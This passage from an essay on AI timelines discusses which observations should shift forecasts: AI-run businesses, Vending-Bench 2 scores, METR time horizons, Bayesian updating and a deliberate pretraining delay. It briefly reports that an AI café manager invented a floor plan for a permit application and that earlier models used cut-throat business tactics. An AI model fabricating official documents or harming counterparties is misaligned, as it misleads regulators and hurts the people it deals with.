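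The critics don't all make the same predictions, so a single result can refute one critic's argument without counting against another's. A critic who expects diminishing returns cares most about what happens when compute growth slows, while one who expects bottlenecks could see AI research accelerate for years and still predict steady demand for human labour.

Wiblin considers AI's performance on messy tasks one of the most important unknowns, and the experiments he describes are still crude. Andon Labs put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. Many new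 cafés fail under human management too, so these losses are weak evidence, but Wiblin would change his view a lot if the businesses began to make a profit and compete with human managers.

Results on Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, are easier to compare over time. Models finished with about $1,000 in July 2025 and about $10,000 by July 2026, while the benchmark's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. If earnings keep growing tenfold a year, AI will pass the human figure around April 2027. Earnings far below $60,000 at that point would suggest slower progress on messy work. However, newer models sometimes earn less because their developers have trained them not to use cut-throat tactics, so the score doesn't measure ability alone.

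Companies would need to publish the hours people spend helping AI systems and checking their work, on tasks of the same kind and length each time. A simple count of human interventions isn't enough, for the same reasons that OpenAI's figures are hard to interpret.

Kwa's model assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly. Wiblin expects a slowdown around 2030 because the AI industry will by then use so much of the world's chip and memory output that it can no longer grow by diverting supply from phones and gaming. A slowdown would be the cleanest test of diminishing returns, but it may come too late. If AI fully automates its own research in 2027 or 2028, we will never see how well today's methods would have worked with slower compute growth.

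A better test of automation than employment is whether companies need fewer hours of human work for each unit of finished output, and whether wages for that work fall. Employment in a job can also fall because of a recession, or rise because the job's product has become cheaper. A large fall in hours and wages would show that AI replaces many workers, but not that firms can do without the rest.

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance what would trigger a change in forecast. They say people with long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger may be close, since at METR's latest pace the 50% horizon would reach two working weeks around March 2027. But a critic who thinks clean tests exaggerate AI's usefulness would want to see the projects done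 inside a company.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would point to shorter timelines, and twofold or less to longer ones. He also thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two. By autumn 2026, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was more than four times what those two companies and xAI had together at the end of 2025, and the growth of time horizons hadn't slowed. By the standards he had set, he was right to move his dates earlier.

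### How far one observation should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation on one view / its probability on the other)

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to the view that the trend leads to full automation and the view that extrapolation overshoots. The forecaster thinks the human time needed for delegated tasks of a fixed length has a 60% chance of halving during 2027 if the first view is right, and a 20% chance if the second is. Halving is three times as likely on the first view, so if it happens, the probability of that view rises from 50% to 75%.

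If the fall doesn't happen, the same person has to lower their probability for the first view to 33%, because the absence of a fall had a 40% chance on that view and an 80% chance on the second. Anyone who would count the fall as evidence but ignore its absence is not testing the forecast.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. Someone who begins at 5%, because such changes rarely happen, moves only to 14% after the same observation, while someone who begins at 80% moves to 92%. So Williams and the AI Futures Project can accept the same measurement and still disagree. A second, independent observation of the same strength would take someone at 75% to 90%. Staff surveys, capability scores and METR's assessment at Anthropic aren't independent, because they all describe the same models at the same company.

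Evidence that is equally likely on both views shouldn't move forecasters toward either one. Saturated benchmarks are the most common example. According to Wiblin, a human's answer is now preferred to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time on GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified office tasks. Both sides expect AI to do well on tasks that someone has already specified, and a rise from 95% to 98% would be no evidence about whether AI can do whole jobs. Saturation also makes measurements less precise, as Cotra found with Opus 4.6.

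Mathematics has become a similar case. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was strong evidence against the view that AI couldn't produce important new results. But Wiblin had already decided in July to assume that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and to watch how it does on messy work instead.

One late or disappointing model is weak evidence about the pace of AI progress, since a developer may delay a release for many reasons or choose a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. GPT-5 seemed like a failure to many people, although Wiblin points out that it was exactly on trend. Greenblatt later explained that most of the change in his view came from 2025 as a whole rather than from GPT-5.

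One unusually good model is also weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. Claude Mythos looked like the start of an acceleration, but Wiblin suggested that Anthropic had simply trained a much larger model earlier than usual. Making the case for a more lasting change required measurements of several models.

### Deliberate delay

Progress can also slow because companies choose to slow it. In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to allow time to improve security and alignment (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The delay is therefore not evidence for or against diminishing returns.

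On a chart, a delayed release could look like slower technical progress. Suppose a developer's next model would have doubled the time horizon after 3.6 months, but is released six weeks late. The doubling will appear to have taken five months, almost 40% longer, even if nothing about the technology has changed.

The two explanations predict different performance from the model. If returns are diminishing, the model should be weaker than earlier trends would suggest for its effective compute. If the company merely waited, the model should be as strong as expected, or slightly stronger because research continued in the meantime. Forecasters can also compare the company with developers that didn't postpone training.

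The effects of other measures may be harder to distinguish from a technical slowdown. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, points out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. With less research going into better models, progress could slow even if each researcher achieves as much as before.

Deliberate delays also make conditional forecasts harder to judge. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date assumes no substantial slowdown, so the project could blame a miss on any restraint companies had shown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes that excuse harder to use by estimating how much each measure matters.

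| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2028 and companies have done no more than postpone such a run, deliberate delay won't explain why the forecast was wrong.
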